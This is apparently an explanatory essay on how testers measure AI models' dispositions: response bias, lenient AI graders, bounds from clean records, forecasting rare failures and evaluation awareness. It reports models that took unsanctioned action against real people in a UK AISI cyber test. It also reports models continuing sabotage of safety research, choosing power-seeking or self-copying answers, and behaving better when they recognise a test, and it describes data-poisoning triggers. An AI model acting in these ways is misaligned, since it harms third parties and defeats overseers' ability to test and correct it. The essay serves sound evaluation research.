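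For each personality trait, they calculated the correlation between respondents' average forward and reversed answers. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who agree more with the forward questions agree less with the reversed ones. It is positive if respondents differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. Under the equation above, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2, or 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the variation between people and 81 to 90% between models.

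Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 questions. Leaving them out lowered the correlations slightly, but they remained between +0.55 and +0.74.

The bias also explains why so many questionnaires have seemed to work on models. Psychologists often judge a test's reliability by how closely the answers to its questions agree, using Cronbach's alpha, which applies the Spearman-Brown formula to questions instead of occasions. A shared bias makes the answers to forward questions agree just as a shared trait would. On instruments with few or no reversed questions, the models' alphas ran from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider very good. On balanced instruments, the agreement fell to around zero. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reversed questions and the average agreement was −0.95 for models, compared with −0.41 for people.

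Behavioural tasks had the same problem. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to answer "B" regardless of content will look risk-seeking. Asking for a choice instead of a self-description does not remove response bias unless the tester also varies which label each option gets.

Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the relation was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten commercial models were less biased than the open ones. Their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also report that commercial models are consistently more biased than the average human profile, but this is a stricter standard than a typical person. Averaging thousands of people cancels upward biases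 against downward ones, so the average profile has less bias than most of the people in it.

Half of the open models had at most about 7.5 billion parameters, so the 81 to 90% applies mainly to models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The main tests also used a temperature of zero, at which a model that leans slightly towards "4" answers "4" every time. This could exaggerate the bias, although Meyer and colleagues also found the link between balance and reliability when they read the answer probabilities directly.

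The percentages also describe differences between models. If all 56 models were equally and strongly agreeable, the trait would explain none of the variation between them, and even tiny differences in bias would explain all of it. In fact, most of the models' trait estimates were near the midpoint, so the inventory did not reveal a strong shared trait either. But items such as "I like to go to parties" may be the wrong ones to give a program, and Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions.

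Wulff also co-wrote *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026), which found stable differences between models after separating out response bias. The study had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness and morality, five times each, at a temperature of 1. It divided the variation in the ratings into what all the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, its particular response to each word, and noise. The particular responses accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, far more than chance would produce. A model's unusual ratings on 13 of the 14 scales also helped predict its unusual ratings on the remaining one. A general tendency to rate high or low can't explain these differences in how models respond to content. Kriegmair and Wulff acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the differences predict anything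 about conduct.

### Reliable scores from assigned characters

An earlier study seems to contradict Meyer and colleagues. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested 18 models and concluded that some produce reliable and valid personality scores. They gave each model two personality questionnaires of different lengths and origins, along with 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. To get a spread of scores from a single model, they combined 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes"), five ways of introducing a question and five ways of presenting the answers, which made 1,250 simulated respondents.

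Serapio-García and colleagues compared models' scores on two personality questionnaires. For GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest model they tested, scores for the same trait correlated at 0.90 on average. For models without post-training, the correlations were near zero. The researchers also checked whether each trait correlated more strongly with itself on the other questionnaire than with different traits. They wanted an average gap of at least 0.40, and five of the 18 models reached it. This is evidence against a pure response habit, which would not make extraversion correlate more strongly with extraversion than with agreeableness.

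The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of variation. Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models in their default state, while Serapio-García and colleagues compared 1,250 versions of the same model, most of which differed in the character they had to play. The correlations in the second study show that a good model can answer two questionnaires consistently while playing a character. We would need other evidence to know whether the model has those traits when it isn't playing a character.

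### Self-description and conduct

Balanced questions correct for a model's habit of agreeing, but not for its habit of giving the flattering answer. A model trained to sound kind will agree that it is considerate and disagree that it starts quarrels, so it will score high for agreeableness on a balanced test whether or not it behaves kindly.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' self-descriptions with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking. Another tested sycophancy by asking for a view on a moral dilemma, then repeating the question with a user's opposing opinion attached. The paper measured honesty by how well the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy, which is narrower than what people usually mean by honesty.

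Only about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, but only the Qwen model was clearly above chance.

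This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Han and colleagues compared runs of the same model that differed only in temperature, a general system prompt and chance. A model with a perfectly steady trait would describe itself the same way in every run, so there would be no differences in self-description to match with differences in behaviour. The predictions about which way a trait should shift behaviour are also debatable. Agreeable people tend to be more sycophantic, but a developer might well train a model to be friendly without being sycophantic.

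Their experiment with assigned personas avoids the first problem because it changed the models' self-descriptions a great deal. Telling the models to be agreeable raised their self-reported agreeableness so much that a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was in use by about 50. For sycophancy, a score one standard deviation higher multiplied those odds by about 1.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The result varied a little with the persona's wording, but in every version the self-descriptions changed far more than the conduct.

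Self-reports and behavior can also diverge during a conversation, so a tester who relies on self-reports can miss a change. In *Stable Personas*, the self-ratings of models playing strong versions of a persona changed by an average of only 0.2 points between the sixth and eighteenth turns. Over the same turns, observers' ratings of how strongly the models showed the persona fell by between 2.7 and 4 points.

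### Question order and wording

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, collected over two million answers from 25 open models. They asked the same personality questions in 250 different orders, each in a single conversation, and also tried 100 paraphrases of each question. They set the temperature to zero in these tests, so nearly all the variation in answers came from the changes in order and wording.

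Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 points per question on a five-point scale. If answers to different questions shifted independently, a trait score averaged over nine questions would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1, but it would be higher if they tended to shift together. Paraphrasing the questions added significantly to the variation caused by reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones.

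Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the questions to suit a program, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers were about as unstable as before, so unsuitable questions cannot fully explain the instability.

The order of the questions matters only when earlier questions and answers remain in the conversation. A tester can avoid the effect by asking each question in a new conversation. If she needs to ask them all in one conversation, she can randomise the order on each run. This turns the systematic error that a fixed order would cause into random error, which averaging can reduce.

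Seeing its earlier answers can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, the same 120 questions three times. It gave identical answers to 87% of them when nothing changed between runs, but to only 12% when the researchers reworded the answer options. This rose again to 70% when the model could see its previous answers within each run. Sandhan and colleagues suggest that the model used those answers as examples to follow, so some of the extra agreement may be only imitation.

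### Shared templates and AI graders

Scenario tests can have the same problems as questionnaires. Suppose the honest act is always option B, and a model chooses it in 90% of runs. When the tester swaps the labels, the model chooses the honest act in only 70%. The average of the two versions is 80%, and half the difference, ten points, is the model's bias toward the letter B. Without the swap, the tester would have reported 90%, and adding more runs would not have corrected it.

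The text that scenarios share can have a similar effect. If every story about the accounts assistant ends with the user asking "Is everything in order?", the model may confess because the question invites a confession. A thousand such stories would measure how honest the model is when someone asks, but would reveal little about whether it volunteers a mistake. Similar stories reduce the effective number of observations, and their shared ending can also raise the average.

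An AI grader adds its own bias to every trial. Suppose the accounts assistant clearly admits its mistake in 60% of runs and drops a vague hint in the other 40%. A grader that accepts every clear admission and half of the hints will report an admission rate of 80%. Running the same scenario 10,000 times would reduce the standard error to 0.4 points, but the reported rate would still be 20 points too high.

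In a minimal pair, an error that adds the same amount to both rates cancels out, but the lenient grader's error can differ between the two versions. If a tight deadline lowers the true rate of clear admissions from 60% to 50%, the grader's figure falls from 80% to 75%, half the true drop. The grader might also be more likely to count a hint as an admission when the transcript shows that the assistant was in a hurry, which would distort the comparison further.

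Graders probably differ in how severely they judge moral conduct. Kriegmair and Wulff found an especially large general bias on the morality scale, with some models consistently rating words higher than others did. Rating single words is much simpler than judging a conversation, but Messing's finding that the choice of judge contributed a lot to the uncertainty of a safety test supports the same conclusion.

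### Designs that separate the two

In a scenario test, the equivalent of a reversed question is a situation where the same habit leads to the wrong act. Half of the stories about accounts could give the assistant a wrong figure, so that the honest act is to admit the mistake. The other half could give it a right figure and a user who wrongly suspects a mistake, so that the honest act is to stand by the figure. A model that apologises whenever anyone questions a number would do well on the first half and badly on the second, while an honest model should do well on both.

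With reversal, the two halves may not measure quite the same thing. Standing by a correct figure takes some firmness as well as honesty, so a low score on that half would need a closer look. For questionnaires, Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier alternative, which is to reverse the answer scale for half of the questions without changing their wording. Nobody has tested this yet. Reversing the scale for *all* the questions does not separate the trait from the bias.

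Testers should also vary the other parts of a prompt. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) divides a query into five parts: the instruction, the wording of the question, the language, the labels of the options and their order. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) argues for varying a prompt's components together. A model might, for example, favour "A" under one instruction but not under another. With three versions of each of the five parts, a tester can run all 243 combinations on a model in an afternoon. Response bias seems to be a bigger problem in models than in people, but it is also much easier to detect in models.

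Several graders work best when each one scores every reply, because the tester can then estimate how lenient each is compared with the others. Kriegmair and Wulff used a similar approach to separate each model's general tendency from its response to particular words. Comparing graders can't reveal a bias they all share. In Kriegmair and Wulff's study, the models' ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.48 to 0.67), so AI graders could agree closely with one another and still be wrong by human standards. If people score a random sample of the replies and find that the grader accepts half of the vague hints, the tester can correct the 80% in the accounts example to (80 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 60%.

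The most demanding check is whether different methods agree. A tester could compare a model's self-description, its choices in written scenarios, observers' ratings of its conversations and its behavior in a long task with real files. The tester could also measure its internal activations. A habit of choosing option B cannot explain why a model corrects a spreadsheet error without being asked, nor can a lenient grader explain the model's answers to a multiple-choice test. Agreement is most convincing when the methods have little in common. Serapio-García and colleagues used 11 extra tests, but all were questionnaires, so a model that had learned how a kind person fills in forms could have done well on all of them.

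## Rare acts and situations no one tested

Even after correcting for response habits and lenient graders, a tester has only an average, and she can't tell from it whether a model's lies are scattered across situations or concentrated in a few. Scoring each situation separately, as with the two models that were truthful in 95% of runs, helps only if she runs each situation more than once. Suppose one model lies in 1% of runs in every situation, while another always lies in 1% of situations and never in the rest. If she runs each of 1,000 situations once, she should expect ten lies from either model.

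### Scattered and concentrated failures

With 20 runs of each situation, each model should tell about 200 lies. The first model's lies would be spread over about 180 situations, while the second model's would all fall in about ten. Two runs of each situation would usually be enough to tell the models apart, because the first model would hardly ever lie twice in the same situation.

The two models also call for different precautions. A user of the first model can ask the same question three times and use the majority answer. With the second model she would get the same lie three times, but a company that knew about the ten bad situations could avoid using the model in them. Repetition also helps anyone who wants the first model to misbehave, since 300 attempts at the same request would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

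### What a clean record allows

Sometimes a tester sees no failures at all. If a model lies with probability *p* in each of *n* independent runs, the chance that it tells the truth in all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, she sets this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call it the *rule of three*.

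After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the lying rate is 0.03%, or 300 lies in a million comparable conversations. The model may never lie, but the results are also consistent with a rate a little under 300 per million. Getting the bound down to one per million would take about three million clean runs. Even a one-in-a-million failure rate would produce about one harmful reply a day in a model that receives a million queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

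The rule shows how much evidence the strict standard in Doris's babysitter example requires. To be 95% sure that a babysitter would harm a child on fewer than one evening in 10,000, parents would need 30,000 evenings without harm, or about 82 years of nightly babysitting. A tester can run a model 30,000 times within days.

However, the runs have to be independent, and reruns of one scenario tend to resemble each other. Suppose the 10,000 clean runs consist of 200 runs of each of 50 scenarios. If the model's lies are scattered evenly, like those of the first model above, the bound is 0.03%. If they are concentrated in certain situations, like the second model's, only the number of scenarios counts, and the model could still lie every time in up to 3/50, or 6%, of situations. These bounds differ by a factor of 200, and the tester can't tell from the record which one applies, because it contains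 no lies whose pattern she could examine.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small test

Counting failures does not measure how close the model came to failing. Two prompts may each produce 100 honest replies, even though the probability of a lie is one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities, called elicitation probabilities, to predict failures that a small test has not produced.

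The researchers first measure the elicitation probability of every prompt in the test. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and most of the risk usually comes from a few prompts with unusually high ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches, so that *Q*(1,000) is roughly the highest to expect among 1,000 prompts. They want to estimate *Q*(*n*) for an *n* much larger than the number of prompts tested.

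Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests how the highest values should grow. Jones and colleagues assume a form in which −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold, so a plot of −ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) against ln *n* should be a straight line. They fit that line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, which is multiplication by two-thirds. Applying the same factor again gives the last two rows of the table.

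| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A thousand single runs would almost certainly have shown no misbehavior, but the forecast is that 100,000 prompts would include one that makes the model misbehave about once in 60 tries.

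Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on misuse. They had a model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They then forecast the worst case from a small sample of the requests and checked the forecast against a much larger sample. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried for the worst request, 72% were.

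The average error across those settings was a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The average absolute error was under two percentage points, so these large misses probably involve very small probabilities, such as predicting one in a trillion when the truth is one in a hundred million.

The forecast was too low in 34% of cases. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

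To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which can be calculated without sampling any replies. But a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests. Three times out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

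Another of their experiments is closer to a test of character. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used a small sample of these prompts to forecast the highest probability of the bad answer under any system prompt. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, but by 14 when no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. Developers would most need a forecast in those cases. The researchers warn that answers to a small set of artificial questions may not match what the model does in open-ended work.

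Small risks can also add up across many prompts, even if no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful reply. If a model receives 500,000 different prompts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^500,000, or about 39%.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Jones and colleagues needed an elicitation probability for every prompt, and small probabilities are slow to measure by repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues showed that a single run can miss many harmful replies. They gave five open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' training. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most probable answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests had at least one harmful reply. For Olmo 3 7B,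 the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

A count of requests with at least one harmful reply is very sensitive to grading errors. If the AI grader wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. The same grader flagged any replies for only 17.9% of requests with Olmo, so false alarms can't explain most of Llama's 74% unless the grader was much worse at judging Llama's replies than Olmo's. But they could explain a good part of the lower figures.

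To estimate small probabilities with fewer runs, Angell and colleagues use a technique called *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity as it writes, which pushes it towards harmful replies. They sample from this version and give each harmful reply a weight:

weight = probability of the reply under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

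The sum of the weights, divided by the number of samples, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful reply. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful replies half the time, and is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those replies. The estimate is then 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the unsafe version would include about 250 harmful replies, whereas 500 from the original would most likely include none.

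The method's estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer runs. When the researchers looked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to ordinary questions, the estimates were at least as accurate as those from direct sampling with the same number of runs. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on most commercial models. It also works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original occasionally misleads users with a half-truth but the unsafe version nearly always tells blatant lies, a sample of 500 could easily miss the half-truths and give an estimate that is much too low.

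Knowing the exact probability of a harmful reply to one wording of a request would be of little use to a developer whose customers will phrase it in their own way. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 of the requests, and the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B's probability of a harmful reply was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

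They then pooled all 7,725 rewordings, used 30% of them to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and found that the forecasts were reliable. If they divided the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request had wordings in both parts, so the forecasts would have been about new wordings of the same requests. Their success would not show that the method works for new kinds of request.

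### Kinds of situation missing from the test

Both forecasting methods assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive in use. The rule of three needs this assumption too, which is why the 300 lies above were per million *comparable* conversations. Let *w* be the share of real conversations that belong to kinds missing from the test. If *f* is the failure rate in the kinds she tested and *g* the rate in the missing kinds, the overall rate is

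(1 − *w*)·*f* + *w*·*g*.

More runs of the same test narrow down *f*, but *g* could still be anything from 0 to 100%. If *w* is 1%, 10,000 clean runs give an upper bound of about 1.03% on the overall rate, and ten million clean runs lower it to almost exactly 1%. The tester would learn more from writing one scenario of the missing kind than from the extra 9,990,000 runs.

Tests by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, show how much the kind of situation matters. The institute gave models AI safety research to do and watched for sabotage. Three Anthropic models, including Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, showed none. In later tests of newer models, UK AISI again found no model that began sabotage unprompted, and a manual review attributed the few cases flagged by the AI grader to grading errors. But when the testers placed models partway through a sabotage attempt, most of them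 sometimes continued it. A tester who had used only the first situation might have reported that the models don't sabotage research.

A behaviour may also depend on one specific condition. In data poisoning, someone plants text in a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears. UK AISI suggests, from work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that this may be easier than people had believed. If the phrase is five words long and each word is one of 5,000 common ones, there are about 3 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, so random prompts will practically never include it. Forecasting doesn't help either, because a curve fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in a sample without the phrase is unrelated to what the phrase does.

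The condition need not be something that anybody planted. UK AISI notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success, and that its tests might not catch this. A thousand runs in which success looks doubtful would put no limit on what such a model does when success looks certain. (A model may also behave well because it recognises a test, which is a separate problem.)

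To improve coverage, Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past conversations or from a small trial release. This works for common situations as long as future use resembles past use, but users find new tasks for new models, and people who want to misuse a model change their requests once the old ones stop working. A small trial also misses much of what is rare. A kind of conversation that comes up once in 100,000 will probably be missing from a trial of 10,000.

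Testers can also search for failures, for example by having one model rewrite scenarios until another misbehaves. UK AISI considers this an important next step, provided that the scenarios stay realistic. A search can find a bad situation that a random sample would miss, but it gives no failure rate. Jones and colleagues also warn that it can turn up failures too unlikely ever to occur in practice. If a search finds nothing, the testers may have tried the wrong scenarios.

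Some situations may come up only after a developer starts to use the model. Anthropic reviewed its model Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, while it was monitoring that internal use. Long tasks on a live network were hard to reproduce in such a short review. The institute concludes that developers should release models in stages and keep monitoring them, which in effect makes early use part of the test.

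### Ten runs out of 122

UK AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 gives observed rates for a serious and unexpected kind of conduct. The institute ran a cyber security challenge on a simulated network 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, a model went beyond the task and took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
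|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5. The overall figure of 8% does not describe any one model, and it would have changed if the institute had run Mythos 5 more or less often.

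If the 43 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be roughly 10% to 35%. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence in their favour. If they shared the 44 runs about equally, each had around nine. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still complete nine runs without misbehaving about 12% of the time. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the evaluation in simulation. They found similar results in models from other developers, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

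None of these rates applies to ordinary use. UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within its scope. The institute says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

Anthropic later restarted the model from one point in the transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the same attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Its rate over whole runs was 21%, so an attack was much more likely from this point than from the start of a run. Because Anthropic chose the point knowing that an attack had followed, the 83% shows what Mythos 5 tends to do there, but not how often it gets into such a position.

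Nobody can replay a moment in a person's life. Suppose a charity's treasurer has kept honest accounts for 30 years and then discovers a large legacy that no one else knows about. Her friends have seen her handle small sums correctly thousands of times, but they have at most one observation of what she does when she could safely steal a fortune. If she reports the legacy, setting *n* to 1 in the equation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 95% on how often she would steal in that situation, so her honest act rules out only rates higher than that. Most treasurers never face such a choice, so their records contain no direct evidence of what they would do.

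With a model, the tester can write the treasurer's afternoon as a scenario and run it 1,000 times. If every run is honest, the bound for that scenario is 0.3%, which is far stronger evidence about a decisive temptation than anyone could have about a person. But she has to think of the scenario first. People have long experience of what tempts other people, such as money, fear and love, so they know roughly when to worry. Testers have only a few years' experience of language models, and a task that looks impossible to complete within the rules would not have been an obvious temptation to test.

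## Behaviour under observation and the motives behind it

A tester may think of the treasurer's temptation and write a scenario about it. But if the model recognises the scenario as a test and behaves better because of that, even a thousand honest runs are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, or its stated belief that someone is.

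### How well models recognise tests

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best scores as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

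Li and colleagues then tested 12 newer models on 746 new transcripts. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. These scores depend partly on the method, since a set of questions that worked well for one model lowered another's score by up to 0.08. Models of every family were also more likely to judge that a transcript came from real use if a Claude model had written it.

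These scores show what a model can do when someone asks. To find out whether it thinks about tests unprompted, researchers look for remarks about them in its written reasoning. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of runs with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of the training of o3, an OpenAI model. These runs were on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This part of the training rewarded o3 for solving problems, included no alignment tests and came before any safety training. In a follow-up on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) add that the remarks stayed at zero on tests of ability, so o3 was not mentioning tests more often everywhere.

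A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activations of six models, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. From these activations, a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance in all six models.

Anthropic now uses evidence from models' internal states in its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. An AI judge made these assessments from an investigator's readings of the model's internal states, so the figures depend on the accuracy of both the readings and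 the judge. They may also be too low, because Anthropic has warned that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe (Business Standard, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

How often a model recognises a test depends heavily on the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own runs. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs as tests in every group of conventional tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py".

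In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) imitated a real programming assistant much more carefully. On ordinary tasks, the best model could tell the results from real use only 62% of the time. But the same models still judged scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research to be more test-like than real use, because the task itself was suspicious, and more realistic software would not fix that. If a real user set the same odd task, though, the model would presumably also be suspicious, and the test would still represent that kind of use.

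### The same error in every scenario

Recognising a test distorts the results only if it changes what the model does. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model believes it is in a test, and *b* the share of real conversations in which it believes this. Let *h*₁ be its rate of honesty when it believes it is in a test, and *h*₀ its rate when it does not. If the test scenarios otherwise resemble real ones, the tester measures *a*·*h*₁ + (1 − *a*)·*h*₀, while the true rate in use is *b*·*h*₁ + (1 − *b*)·*h*₀. The difference is

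error = (*a* − *b*) × (*h*₁ − *h*₀).

Suppose a model recognises 99% of test runs and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. If it is honest 98% of the time when it suspects a test and 90% of the time otherwise, the tester will measure an honesty rate of about 97.9%, but the rate in real conversations will be 90.4%. Adding more scenarios in the same artificial style would not reduce this 7.5-point error.

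The style of a question can also suggest the right answer without making the model suspect a test. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter discusses a benchmark question in which a tourist asks whether to choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary. People who compare the two in writing are nearly always animal advocates, so a model that continues that pattern will recommend the sanctuary. The same model might show no concern for animal welfare when booking a holiday for someone who doesn't mention it.

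Researchers need to measure both how often a model detects a test and how detection changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which tested 37 open models, found that these two can differ substantially. A model that recognises every test and acts the same anyway would give accurate results. This is why cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2's awareness affected its choices while offering little estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

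People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Srigley and colleagues (2014) electronically monitored how often hospital staff cleaned their hands, and recorded two to three times as many uses per hour at dispensers an auditor could see as at those out of sight. Psychologists often avoid this problem by hiding the test, as Hartshorne and May did when they secretly recorded the children's answers. Researchers can't hide a test from a model in quite this way, because everything it knows about the situation is in the text it receives, and any inconsistency in that text may reveal the test.

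### Measuring the effect of being tested

A tester can estimate *h*₁ − *h*₀ using a minimal pair that differs only in its signs of testing. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, giving two Anthropic models a task that offered a tempting shortcut. In one version of the prompt, peralice added an opening line telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

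The author calls this work very tentative. It used only one task, and the added line was the one that made the most revealing difference in earlier experiments. The line might have worked by hinting that behaviour mattered, without changing what the model believed about being tested. A tester could check this by adding a line that calls the task a benchmark of speed.

A comparison like this can also underestimate the effect, because the model may already suspect a test without the line. Suppose Fable 5.2 suspected a test in 60% of runs without the line and in all runs with it. The 27-point drop in shortcuts would then come from changing its belief in only 40% of runs, so the full effect of the belief would be 27 / 0.4, or about 68 points. In runs where it suspected nothing, it would take the shortcut about 75% of the time.

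Testers with access to a model's weights can try to directly change whether it believes it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals of evaluation awareness, and this changed safety-relevant behaviour.

The alternative is to compare models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

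The likely reason is that many models misjudged what the test was for. In runs where a model correctly guessed that the aim was to see whether it would respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. Where it guessed instead that it should resist malicious instructions planted in the text, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen did not assign these guesses at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways, and they matched the tests to real sessions only approximately. Even so, the study shows that a tester can't assume a model will behave better in tests than in real sessions, because the value of *h*₁ depends on what the model believes the tester wants.

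Williams and colleagues built their test from real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model. They kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

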